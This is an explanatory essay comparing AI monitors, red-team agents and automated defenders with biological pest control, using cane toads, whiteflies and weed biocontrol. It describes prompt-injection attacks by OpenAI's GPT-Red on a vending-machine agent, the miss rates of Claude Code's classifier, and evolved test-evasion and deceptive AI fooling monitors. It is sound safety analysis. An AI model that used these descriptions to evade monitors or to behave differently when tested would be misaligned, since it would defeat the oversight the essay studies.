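# AI Systems That Police Other AI Systems: Lessons from Biological Control

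## Background: AI systems that police AI, and biological control

A *policing system* is an AI system that watches other AI systems, attacks them to test them, or defends against them. Its target is the *policed system*. As of late 2026, the largest AI developers run policing systems daily, mostly on AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as running commands, editing files or placing orders.

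Biological control is a similar but much older practice in which people release one organism to suppress another. They have done so thousands of times since the late nineteenth century, with results ranging from cheap, lasting success to ecological disaster. Much of the difference came from how the released organism and its target lived, bred and changed afterwards. AI policing systems and the systems they police also change after deployment, which makes the biological record relevant to anyone who has to set up or judge them.

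### Monitors, red-team agents and automated defenders

A *monitor* reads another system's actions or outputs and flags or blocks some of them. Claude Code, the tool Anthropic's Claude models use to write and run software, contains one. It used to ask the user to approve commands before they ran. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in a mode where a second model decides whether to approve commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

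Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the system. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that sorts them into safe and dangerous. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons more slowly through any action it flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed.

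Other monitors work after the fact. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews completed sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents and passes suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the company had in place by October, in order: probes on a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs), a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human response.

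A *red-team agent* attacks another system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. OpenAI announced one called GPT-Red in July 2026. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it specialises in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that a model that reads them does something its user never asked for. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against defending models that were learning too. *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (InternetUA, 2026) describes a test on an AI agent running a vending machine. GPT-Red got the price of an expensive item down to 50 cents, placed an order worth over $100 at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its commercial products and uses the weaknesses it finds to train safer models.

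An *automated defender* finds and repairs weaknesses, or stops attacks, with little human help. Anthropic's Anvil is a current example. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as a system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and to design better safeguards. Because one product can both attack and repair, as Anvil does, the three names are best taken as names of jobs.

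Skye and Eam also tried this kind of repair on a small scale. They took a copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had modified so that it no longer tended to refuse harmful requests, and gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol twelve hours on a server to make it safe again without making it useless. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote sample conversations, trained the damaged copy on them, scored the result on 338 questions, and then started over from the same damaged copy with better samples. Skye and Eam held back another 337 questions until GPT-6.1 Sol had committed to a final version, so that it could not tailor the repair to them. People are more closely involved in a security exercise that OpenAI announced in November 2026, in which its staff and researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use its models to find weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and strengthen them.

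### Why people give this work to AI

The most obvious reason is volume. A developer who works with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, and Anthropic's users approved 97% of such requests. Most were probably harmless, but the habit of approving carries over to the dangerous ones. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and swapped one approval request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers grew fatigued, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at stake, so a careful engineer on a live system would probably do better.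 Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Speed matters most when attackers are automated too. Li and Zhu (2025) argue in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* that attackers can now use large language models to automate their reconnaissance and adapt their exploits as they go. Defenders therefore have less time for each decision, and security teams that route everything through human analysts already respond late and receive too many alerts.

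More skilled AI systems are also harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work on hard problems for long stretches and given limited internal use. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Human testers also seem to miss much of what a capable attacker would find. InternetUA reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Red carried out 84% of the attack scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. People who check such systems unaided are likely to pass many that an AI attacker could break.

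### Biological control

A pest is an organism that damages something people value, such as a crop, a forest or a native species. Many of the worst pests are invasive, meaning they reached a new region and multiplied there. In classical biological control, people look for the pest's natural enemies, usually in the region it came from, and bring one over. This enemy, called the *control organism*, may be a predator, a parasite or a disease.

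*Transforming entomology to adapt to global concerns* (Prade, Sandhi and colleagues, 2023), a record of student debates at the Entomological Society of America, describes the usual course of biological control. People collect a small population of the control organism and release it where the pest is. If the organism survives and breeds there without further help, it has established, and its descendants may spread well beyond the place of release. An organism that establishes can hold a pest down for decades at almost no cost, but nobody can call it back. One that fails to establish has to be reared and released repeatedly, which can be expensive.

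The vedalia beetle is the classic success of biological control. In the 1880s, the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect, was infesting California's orange groves. People introduced the beetle, a small ladybird that feeds on the scale, and the scale declined sharply. The beetle was a cheap solution to an expensive problem, and the case helped build the method's reputation.

It was a good case but not a typical one. The debaters counted over 5,000 introductions in about 120 years, many of which suppressed the pest, but they disagreed on how to judge the overall record. One team pointed to the small number of reports of harm. The other replied that many releases never established, that only some of those that did controlled the pest satisfactorily, and that people had often failed to look for harm afterwards. If people often didn't look, the small number of reports is weak evidence of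 safety.

Two other releases show what can happen over a longer time. Australian scientists released myxoma virus against European rabbits in 1950. It killed enormous numbers of them, but the virus later became less deadly and the rabbits more resistant. Cane toads, introduced to Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles in sugar cane, had little effect on the beetles and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them.

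### Variation, inheritance and selection

Living populations change under pressure when individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring because of their differences (selection). The glasshouse whitefly, a crop pest, has become resistant to conventional insecticides, for example. *Resistance* here means a change in the target that reduces the harm it suffers or its chance of being detected.

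Suppose that 1% of a whitefly population can tolerate a spray, that 80% of the tolerant insects and 20% of the rest survive each treatment, and that survivors breed equally and pass the trait on. The ratio of tolerant to ordinary insects starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 80/20, or four, in each generation. After three generations it is 64 to 99, so 39% of the population is tolerant, and after four it is 256 to 99, or 72%. The population changes this way without any insect learning anything. The factor of four measures the *selection pressure*, the degree to which a given cause makes some variants survive or multiply more than others. A gentler spray would produce a smaller factor and a slower change.

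Some software copies this procedure directly. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that hold a population of candidates, such as attack prompts, and score each one. The program picks high scorers as parents, alters and recombines them to make new candidates, and keeps the best of the old and new for the next round. For AI systems that modify themselves, Dong and colleagues count a change as part of the system's evolution only once later versions start from it.

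Most AI systems change by less literal routes, the most familiar of which is training. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk on building a monitor for harmful prompts, describes a loop in which AI agents keep attacking the live monitor. The next round of training includes the attacks that got through and the harmless prompts that the monitor wrongly blocked. The team then selects versions on two criteria, releasing a new one only if it still catches harmful prompts as well as before and keeps false alarms within a set limit.

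The developer's choices are a second route. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI paused access to it and used what it had learned to build new tests, so a later model has to pass tests that its predecessor never faced. Customers also select, often without realizing it, because they stop using checks that annoy them, whatever the checks' merits. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval step switched off.

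Attackers usually change the fastest. A person can produce variation, selection and inheritance in an afternoon by trying ten approaches, noting which two came close and basing the next ten on those. An AI attacker with a stored memory can do this faster. Neither needs to change a model's trained parameters.

*Coevolution* is change on two sides, where each side's changes affect what works for the other. An attacker and a monitor can coevolve. According to Dong and colleagues, new attacks alter which defences still work, and the updated defences then alter which attacks succeed. Li and Zhu likewise treat attacker and defender as two coupled processes that have to be analysed together. The whitefly's resistance is not an example of coevolution, because only the insect changes, not the insecticide.

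### Arms races, collateral harm and stable equilibria

An *arms race* is coevolution in which both sides keep improving, so that later versions beat earlier opponents. The usual chart of results can hide it completely. Take the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal, and suppose that someone has kept old copies of both sides and run them against each other. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

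| | Against the January defender | Against the June defender |
|---|---|---|
| January attacker | 20% | 5% |
| June attacker | 60% | 20% |

The figure for the current attacker against the current defender is 20% in both January and June, so tracking it alone would hide the large improvement on both sides that the other two cells show. In *cycling*, by contrast, old strategies return and neither side improves overall. A new attacker may beat last month's defender but lose to one from the year before, because that older defender guarded against the strategy that has just returned.

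*Collateral harm* is damage that a control organism or policing system does to anything other than its target. The Asian ladybird, which people introduced to the United States to eat aphids, has driven down native ladybirds in many regions, according to Prade and colleagues. Measuring such harm requires counting the bystanders and comparing places or periods with and without the release. For a monitor, the most obvious bystanders are harmless actions. When Anthropic ran the earlier version of its monitor on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the full two-pass check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5%, or about 850. But on a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the second pass raised the share that the monitor failed to block from 6.6% to 17%.

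A *stable equilibrium* is a state to which both sides return after a small disturbance. A flat line is weak evidence for one, since the arms race in the table also produces a flat line. A return to the earlier level after a shock would be better evidence. For example, a pest population might jump after a mild winter and fall back to its earlier density within a few seasons. Similarly, an attack success rate might rise when a new trick circulates and return to its old level after the next update. This would suggest a stable equilibrium only if old copies of each side still did about as well as new ones.

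One deployment can show several of these outcomes at once, because each concerns a different quantity. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's monitor for Anthropic by attacking it. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The monitor now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. One improvement by the defender does not establish an arms race, but one would begin to develop if attackers responded with better attacks. The same monitor could also keep blocking a small, steady share of harmless work, which is collateral harm, while the rate of well-meant but unauthorised actions stayed the same.

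Stability also does not determine how much damage continues. If attacks on a payment system succeed 2% of the time, and the rate returns to 2% after every disturbance, a million attempts a month still produce 20,000 successful attacks. A pest population can likewise be stable at a density that ruins the crop every year.

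## Decide whether the comparison with biology applies

Training, developers' choices and attackers' trial and error can all change AI systems in ways that resemble natural selection. During 2026 several biologists, philosophers and AI researchers debated how close the resemblance is. They mostly wanted to know whether evolving AI could threaten humanity, but to answer that they had to work out two things that anyone setting up a policing system also needs to know: what allows an AI system to evolve, and who or what does the selecting.

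### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument began in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract on The Living Library. This doesn't require genes, only information that is copied, changed and sorted by success, as The Brighter Side of News explains in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Success for an animal means surviving and reproducing, while for an AI system it could mean that people reuse it, train it further or merge it with another model because it did better than the alternatives.

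Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings. In a *breeder* setting, people decide what counts as success and control which variants get copied. Researchers have bred better prompts this way for years. The AutoML-Zero project started from basic mathematical operations and, by evolving short programs, rediscovered some of the core ideas of machine learning.

In an *ecosystem* setting, whatever persists and spreads becomes more common, without anyone selecting it. The standard example is Tierra, Tom Ray's digital world, built more than thirty years ago, where small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Some turned into parasites, which skipped the demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites exploited the old ones, all without Ray programming any of these behaviours.

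*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a variant escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a control removes 99 of every 100 variants. If the survivors escaped because of a trait they can pass on, the next generation descends entirely from variants that had it, and the same control will remove far fewer of them.

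In an early, small-scale case, software evolved to hide its behaviour during a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from copying themselves too fast, so he had the system test each new mutant in isolation and delete any that copied faster than its parent. According to the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, the organisms evolved to copy slowly during the tests and quickly the rest of the time.

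The argument depends on two conditions. First, survivors must differ from the rest in some lasting way. If a spray simply missed a few leaves, the insects on those leaves are no more tolerant of it than the others. Second, survival must affect what comes next. A monitor that blocks a command in one session creates no selection unless the block influences later sessions, whether through training, a stored memory or a person who takes note.

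### Domesticated or feral

*Evolvable AI* was partly a response to two philosophers, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who had argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that people worried about AI evolution were using too loose a definition. Variation, inheritance and selection are minimal conditions that are met on a farm as fully as in a forest, so knowing that a population meets them does not tell you which traits will spread. That depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI is domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Breeders have mostly selected dogs for obedience, and AI companies have similar reasons to select for it. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since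 an army could breed AI for lethality just as some people have bred dogs for aggression.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought the comparison with farm animals was too comforting. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow to escape. Developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species because we have more of it. Boudry replied, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that chess programs surpassed every grandmaster long ago without becoming any harder to control. This is weak evidence, because skill at chess gives a program no way to affect the computer it runs on, while skill at coding gives an AI agent many ways to do so.

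They also disagreed about who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors do so for different purposes. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, especially where platforms or adversaries favour models that evade filters. Boudry answered that it is still breeding, but by many breeders, and that medieval farmers had no central programme for their crops either. He seems to be right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose coding agents write and test modified versions of themselves, though Müller and colleagues see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem. People chose the coding tests used to select which agents produce new versions, so an agent that became better at spreading and worse at fixing bugs would not be favoured.

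For someone running a monitor, the disagreement matters less than it first appears. An attacker who builds on whichever prompts slip past a filter is a breeder in Boudry's sense, but the filter will still face harder prompts. Resistance can grow in either setting, though the opportunities to intervene differ. A developer can change the criteria by which it selects its own models, but nobody can do so for programs that copy themselves across the internet. Boudry expects attempts to eradicate feral AI to select for evasion. He thinks the likely result is an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe.

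### Evidence and caution

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered a shorter version of Boudry's case in July. It begins with the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because expert opinion about AI includes the possible collapse of society, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that policy should address the worst outcomes within that range. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of going without a technology, such as the deaths from air pollution that resulted from opposition to nuclear power. He grants that a narrower rule against catastrophes may be reasonable.

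That exchange concerns how to act under uncertainty, so no experiment could settle it, but other parts of the July reply are about evidence. In April the authors had acknowledged that no known AI agent could fully replicate itself and that people still did the maintenance. In July they cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution. The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, which is one ingredient of an ecosystem, but not that populations of them are already varying and competing outside human control.

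The reply also points out that developers cannot read the design of a complex AI, so they judge it by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but an AI model, unlike a dog, can be copied a million times. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no failures, while ten million tasks after release would produce about a hundred.

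Deception is the most relevant point for monitors. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AI gains leverage over people, which could help it acquire further abilities. Boudry thinks AI only appears to deceive. He argues that a moth with false eyespots leaves more offspring if they work, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, which selects against the trait. Whether successful deception affects later generations is a good test, but it doesn't always support his conclusion. If a monitor's verdicts feed back into training, fooling the monitor affects what the next version is like. Retraining also selects only against deception that somebody notices.

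Despite all this, both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, though they disagree about how near the danger is. Szathmáry also makes a larger claim, that AI may bring a change on the scale of the origin of DNA or of many-celled life, and some outside the debate doubt this too. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that the trends he points to, such as growing complexity, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. A policing system can fail in ordinary ways whether or not he is right, so its owner doesn't need to wait for this question to be settled.

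A more practical contribution came from Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into things to check, and they propose five:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist from one version to the next;
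- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting its own instructions;
- whether anything, from a benchmark to the market, favours some variants over others;
- whether it can reach the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud account.

Rana and Singh ask, "Can this system become a lineage?", meaning a line of descent. Developers would keep records of ancestry for prompts, memories and model merges, and would not release a system that could rent its own computing power or deploy itself unsupervised. Rana and Singh offer no data or numerical cut-offs, so most of their thresholds are yes-or-no conditions. These conditions are still useful because an auditor can check them without deciding who is right about the future of humanity. For example, a coding agent with stored memory and command-line access may already have four of the five properties, lacking only the ability to start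 copies of itself.

### Differences that change the predictions

Even an AI system that can evolve may not evolve the way insects do. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Whiteflies don't prepare for next year's insecticide, but developers can look for a weakness and fix it before an attacker finds it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Attackers can also prepare by studying a monitor's published description, so resistance may exist before the policing system is switched on.

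Changes in AI systems can also be made on purpose, whereas useful mutations in biology arise by chance and can take a long time. If a useful mutation occurred once in every 100 million births, a population with a million births per generation would wait about 100 generations for it. An attacker who can work out why a monitor blocked something may need five attempts. In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) reviews research on attacks against learning systems and concludes that attackers target whatever pattern the defending model relies on. Designers can also replace a whole system at once, while living things mostly change in small steps. Resistance can therefore probably appear faster in AI than the biological record suggests, and a small number of attackers offers less protection than a small insect population does.

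Thousands of deployed AI systems may be copies of one model. When a disease reaches a rabbit population, some rabbits survive because they differ from the others. Copies of a monitor with identical settings have no such differences, so an attack that beats one will probably beat them all. A repair can reach all of them just as quickly. Whiteflies build up resistance over several generations, but resistance in AI systems might rise or fall in a single step.

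Learned tricks can also pass between unrelated systems, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. *Evolvable AI* argues that this speeds up adaptation, because an AI system could borrow working code instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Boudry and Friederich argue instead that natural selection has less influence when innovations spread so freely that lines of descent become tangled. Both may be right. Slow adaptation within one family of models becomes a poorer guide to what will happen, and a monitor may meet resistance in a system it has never policed.

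The last difference is that the owner of a policing system can usually switch it off or go back to an earlier version, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it has become established in wild rabbits. This makes a trial much less risky than a biological release. But a policed system that learned to avoid a monitor during training keeps what it learned after the monitor is gone, and an owner can't withdraw an attacking model that someone else has copied.

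### A screening test

Four questions are enough to decide how much of the biological record applies to a particular policing system:

1. Does the policed system change in response to being caught?
2. Does the policing system change too?
3. Which changes faster?
4. What keeps the policing system in use?

If the policed system does not change when caught, biology is of little use for understanding resistance, though the collateral harm recorded in biological control is still relevant. If only the policed system changes, the closest comparison is an insecticide. If the policing system changes too, the closest comparison is a living control organism, and which side gains depends partly on how fast each changes. Unlike a control organism, which persists by feeding on its target, an AI policing system persists because people keep it, possibly for reasons other than how much it catches.

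| Policing system | Does the policed system change when caught? | Does the policing system change? | Which is faster? | What keeps it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor whose verdicts feed training | Yes, throughout training | Only when the developer updates it | Usually the policed system | The developer's view of the trained model |
| Monitor whose verdicts do not feed training | Little, and mostly through people | Only when the developer updates it | Often neither | Its owner's and users' tolerance |
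| Red-team agent in self-play | Yes | Yes | Whichever the developer trains more | Its score, while training lasts |
| Defender on an open network | Yes, through the attackers | Yes, if it learns or its owner updates it | Often the attackers | Its owner's budget and trust |

The difference between the two monitors is easy to miss because they may be the same software. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates it with two people looking for a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it speaks French. The other puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person to ask for it in French, and gets someone who has just looked up the words with ChatGPT. Training on a monitor's verdicts resembles the poster, because the policed system can earn the reward either by behaving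 well or by appearing to.

Whether developers should train this way is disputed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which concerns monitors that read a model's written reasoning, argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. The screening test shows only that the policed system will change, so its owner has to find out in which direction.

A monitor kept out of training can still be informative. MacDermott imagines a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model nine times in ten, meaning a model with aims the developer didn't intend. If 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test, then nine of each would pass out of 100 models, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. If only 1% of models were aligned, and they were just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass would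 raise the chance to about 2%.

Discarding the models that fail is also selection, but choosing among a few finished models exerts far less pressure than thousands of training steps. A monitor kept out of training can still affect it if engineers read the verdicts and adjust the training data until the monitor stops flagging problems. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes the related point that how well a developer can measure alignment after training depends on which measures it left out of training. An owner should therefore trace where each verdict goes before answering the first question.

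A red-team agent in self-play fits the idea of coevolution best, since each side learns from the other. Avida, a digital world in which organisms earn rewards for solving logic problems, provides a precedent. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together there, the conflict repeatedly led to more complex abilities. Like a breeder, the developer in self-play decides how to score each side, how much to train it and when to stop. The developer can therefore choose how fast each side adapts relative to the other instead of having to predict it. We can't tell from the biological record how well a defender trained against one opponent will do against unfamiliar ones.

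The defender on an open network has no such protection. Its owner controls only the defender, while the attackers keep whatever works, share it, and move on to another weak point when someone repairs the last. Li expects spammers to get around every new detection method within weeks, even on a small hobbyist forum where little is at stake. Of the four cases, this is the most like releasing a control organism in the field, and biological experience of resistance is most relevant to it. A low rate of successful attacks in the first month is weak evidence, in this case, that the rate will be low in the sixth.

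## Limit what the policing system can harm

A policing system can do damage even if the systems it polices never adapt to it. It may block legitimate work or crash the machines it is meant to protect, and an owner who counts only what it catches won't notice. People who released control organisms made the same mistake for decades, most famously with the cane toad.

### Cane toads in Australia

Cane toads are large, poisonous toads from Central and South America that eat many kinds of insect. Sugar growers brought some from French Guiana to Puerto Rico in the 1920s to eat crop pests, and 150 toads were taken from there to Hawaii in 1932. In 1935, people shipped 101 of the Hawaiian toads' descendants to Australia and released thousands of their young along the Queensland coast (Kosmala, Christian and colleagues, 2017, *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive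 populations*).

Sugar growers wanted cane toads to eat cane beetles. *A famous failure*, by Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, points out that researchers had studied the toads' ecological damage at length but had never evaluated their effect on the original pests. The paper reports no significant increase in sugar production after the toads were released, and suggests that they may even have helped the beetles by eating some of the insects' native predators. Sugar production also depends on weather and farming methods, so it can't be used to work out how many beetles the toads ate, but the growers got no visible benefit.

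The harm to wildlife was much clearer. Australia had no native toads, so its predators had no experience of toad poison. *Exploiting intraspecific competitive mechanisms to control invasive cane toads* lists fishes, frogs, lizards, snakes, crocodiles and marsupials among the animals the toads have poisoned. The best long-term evidence concerns two large lizards, the yellow-spotted monitor of the tropical north and the lace monitor of the east coast. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted both species at 45 sites, some that toads had not yet reached and others where they had lived for up to 80 years.

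Earlier studies had recorded yellow-spotted monitor numbers falling by more than 90% after toads arrived. Pettit and colleagues found few signs of recovery, even at sites where toads had been present for decades. Lace monitors were about as common with toads as without them. The survey compared different places rather than the same places over time, so some of the differences may have other causes. But yellow-spotted monitors trained to avoid toads survived better than untrained ones, which is good evidence that toads were killing the monitors.

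The two species were equally naive at first. In *Choose your meals carefully*, Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020) offered wild lizards toad legs alongside harmless food. In areas without toads, 60% of the lizards ate the legs, and in areas with toads none did. Lace monitors may learn faster, since in other studies none ate a second toad, whereas every inexperienced yellow-spotted monitor did. They also live in forests and climb trees, while yellow-spotted monitors hunt beside water, where toads gather in the dry season. Other food probably matters too. The 2021 survey recorded an average of 1.7 small mammals per count on the east coast and 0.14 in the tropics, and yellow-spotted monitors remained common at a few places with plenty to eat, such as a beach where turtles lay eggs. Surveying only lace monitors would have suggested that toads were almost harmless.

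Meanwhile the toads spread across more than 1.2 million square kilometres and became better at travelling. When Kosmala, Christian and colleagues ran toads around a circular track for ten minutes at a time, Australian toads went almost twice as far in the cold as Brazilian ones. Wild toads might differ only because they grew up in different conditions, so Kosmala, Brown and colleagues bred toads from Queensland and Western Australia and raised the young in the same enclosures (*The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species*, 2018). The offspring of the western toads travelled farther at 35°C, though the two groups performed equally well at 15°C and 25°C. The researchers tested only 32 animals, but the result suggests that at least part of the change is inherited and that it arose in about 80 years. The toads at the front of an invasion are those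 that have travelled farthest, and they breed with each other, which favours speed even though nobody intended it.

People have tried to undo the release, mostly by catching toads, but the invasion has continued. *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas* estimates that removing only adults has almost no effect, though it suggests that also targeting eggs and tadpoles could work better.

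Much of this followed from the choice of animal. The toad was a generalist that ate many kinds of prey and did not target the beetles in particular. A specialist starves when its prey becomes scarce, but the toads would have survived even if every cane beetle in Queensland had died. Once thousands of toads were breeding in the wild, nobody could remove them.

A monitor with authority to suspend any account or stop any process has the first two of these properties. It can act on almost anything, and it keeps flagging things even when there are no attacks. Its owner can at least switch it off, but that does not restore deleted files or bring back lost customers.

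### Testing a control organism before release

Generalist predators and parasites have lost favour in the biological control of insect pests, partly because they harmed other species and partly because specialists turned out to be more likely to establish and to control the pest. The safer choice is therefore mostly the more effective one too. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* (Hoddle, Warner and colleagues, 2014) describes why people who worked on insect pests used to regard a broad diet as an advantage. A generalist could live on other prey while the pest was rare and would still be numerous when the pest returned. They accepted some harm to other species in order to keep it available.

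Modern programmes therefore quarantine a candidate while they work out its host range, the set of species it can attack. In a choice test, researchers offer it the pest and another species together to see which it prefers. In a no-choice test, they offer only the other species. Choice tests can miss what happens when the pest is absent, for example after the release has succeeded or when the organism wanders into areas without the pest. No-choice tests cover that situation but can exaggerate the danger, because a confined insect may accept a host it would never meet or would ignore outdoors.

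*Using the egg parasitoid Anastatus bifasciatus* (Stahl, Babendreier and Haye, 2018) reports tests of a possible remedy for the brown marmorated stink bug, an Asian pest that was damaging European orchards. The candidate was a small European wasp that lays its eggs inside the eggs of other insects. The researchers shut single wasps in a dish for 24 hours with ten eggs of one species. Of 28 species other than the pest, 23 were suitable for the wasp's young. For 19 of the 28, the share of wasps that produced offspring did not differ significantly from the share that did so on the pest.

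That is a poor result for a wasp meant to be a specialist, but it doesn't show that the wasp would harm 23 species. The oak eggar moth, one of the suitable hosts, drops its eggs on the ground as it flies, and a wasp searching leaves might rarely find them there. Stahl and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out harm and recommended field tests. The wasp is native to Europe, and releasing a native species is usually safer than bringing in a foreign one, but a species released in huge numbers can still spread into neighbouring habitats.

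Both kinds of test apply fairly directly to monitors. Most evaluations resemble a choice test, since they mix attacks with harmless actions and measure how well the monitor separates them. An owner also needs the equivalent of a no-choice test, a long run of ordinary work with no attacks, to see which harmless actions the monitor flags. Real attacks are rare, so the monitor will operate under these conditions on most days.

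The choice of harmless examples matters as much as their number. Stahl and colleagues picked species that were related to the pest, shared its habitat or were already rare. For a monitor that looks for malicious code, the equivalent of related species would include a security researcher testing a company's own servers and an administrator deleting old backups. If the test set contains only office emails and spreadsheets, a low rate of false alarms is weak evidence that the monitor would leave either of them alone.

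### How often releases go wrong

The largest count comes from the control of weeds, where testing began earlier than for insect pests. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 organisms released against weeds and graded their known harm to other plants on a five-step scale.

| Worst known direct harm to other plants | Organisms | Share of 512 |
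|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 469 | 91.6% |
| Occasional feeding or damage, with no lasting fall in numbers | 39 | 7.6% |
| Harm to a plant population | 4 | 0.8% |

All four of the harmful insects attacked cacti or thistles in the same genus as the weed they were meant to eat. That makes the harm fairly predictable, and Suckling and Sforza argue that regulators would not allow such releases today. One of the four, a weevil that eats thistle seeds, was tested before its release in the United States to see whether it would eat crops. It didn't, but it did eat native thistles, which the testing failed to protect because few people in the 1960s thought they were worth protecting.

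The critics' complaint that people often failed to look for harm also applies to the 0.8% figure. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes never studied what happened after release, but they think a large decline in another plant would probably have been noticed anyway. That is plausible for a conspicuous cactus but less so for an obscure herb. Even severe harm can go unstudied for decades. According to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, the first published survey of the toads' effect on Australian wildlife appeared in 1975, forty years after their release.

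Counting all 512 organisms can also make the record look safer than it is. Some never established, and an insect that dies out in its first winter harms nothing. In New Zealand, about 36% failed to establish. If that rate held everywhere, about 328 of the 512 would have established, and 1.2% of those would have done serious harm. If, to take an invented figure, researchers had looked properly at only 100 of the releases and found all four cases among them, the rate among those would be 4%. None of these figures makes weed control look reckless, especially when the weeds themselves do damage. But a monitor's owner who has received few complaints should be just as cautious about concluding that it does little harm, because people whose work it blocks may not know that a monitor was responsible, or whom to tell.

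Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Some critics of laboratory testing argue that it would have kept out several control organisms that later worked well and harmed nothing. A developer who rejects every monitor that ever makes a mistake will also have no monitor.

### Harm across a border

Safety also depends on where an organism ends up. A moth that eats prickly pear became famous for clearing the cactus from Australia, which has no native cacti. People later took the same moth to the Caribbean, and from there it reached Florida, where it now threatens rare native cacti even though its diet has hardly changed.

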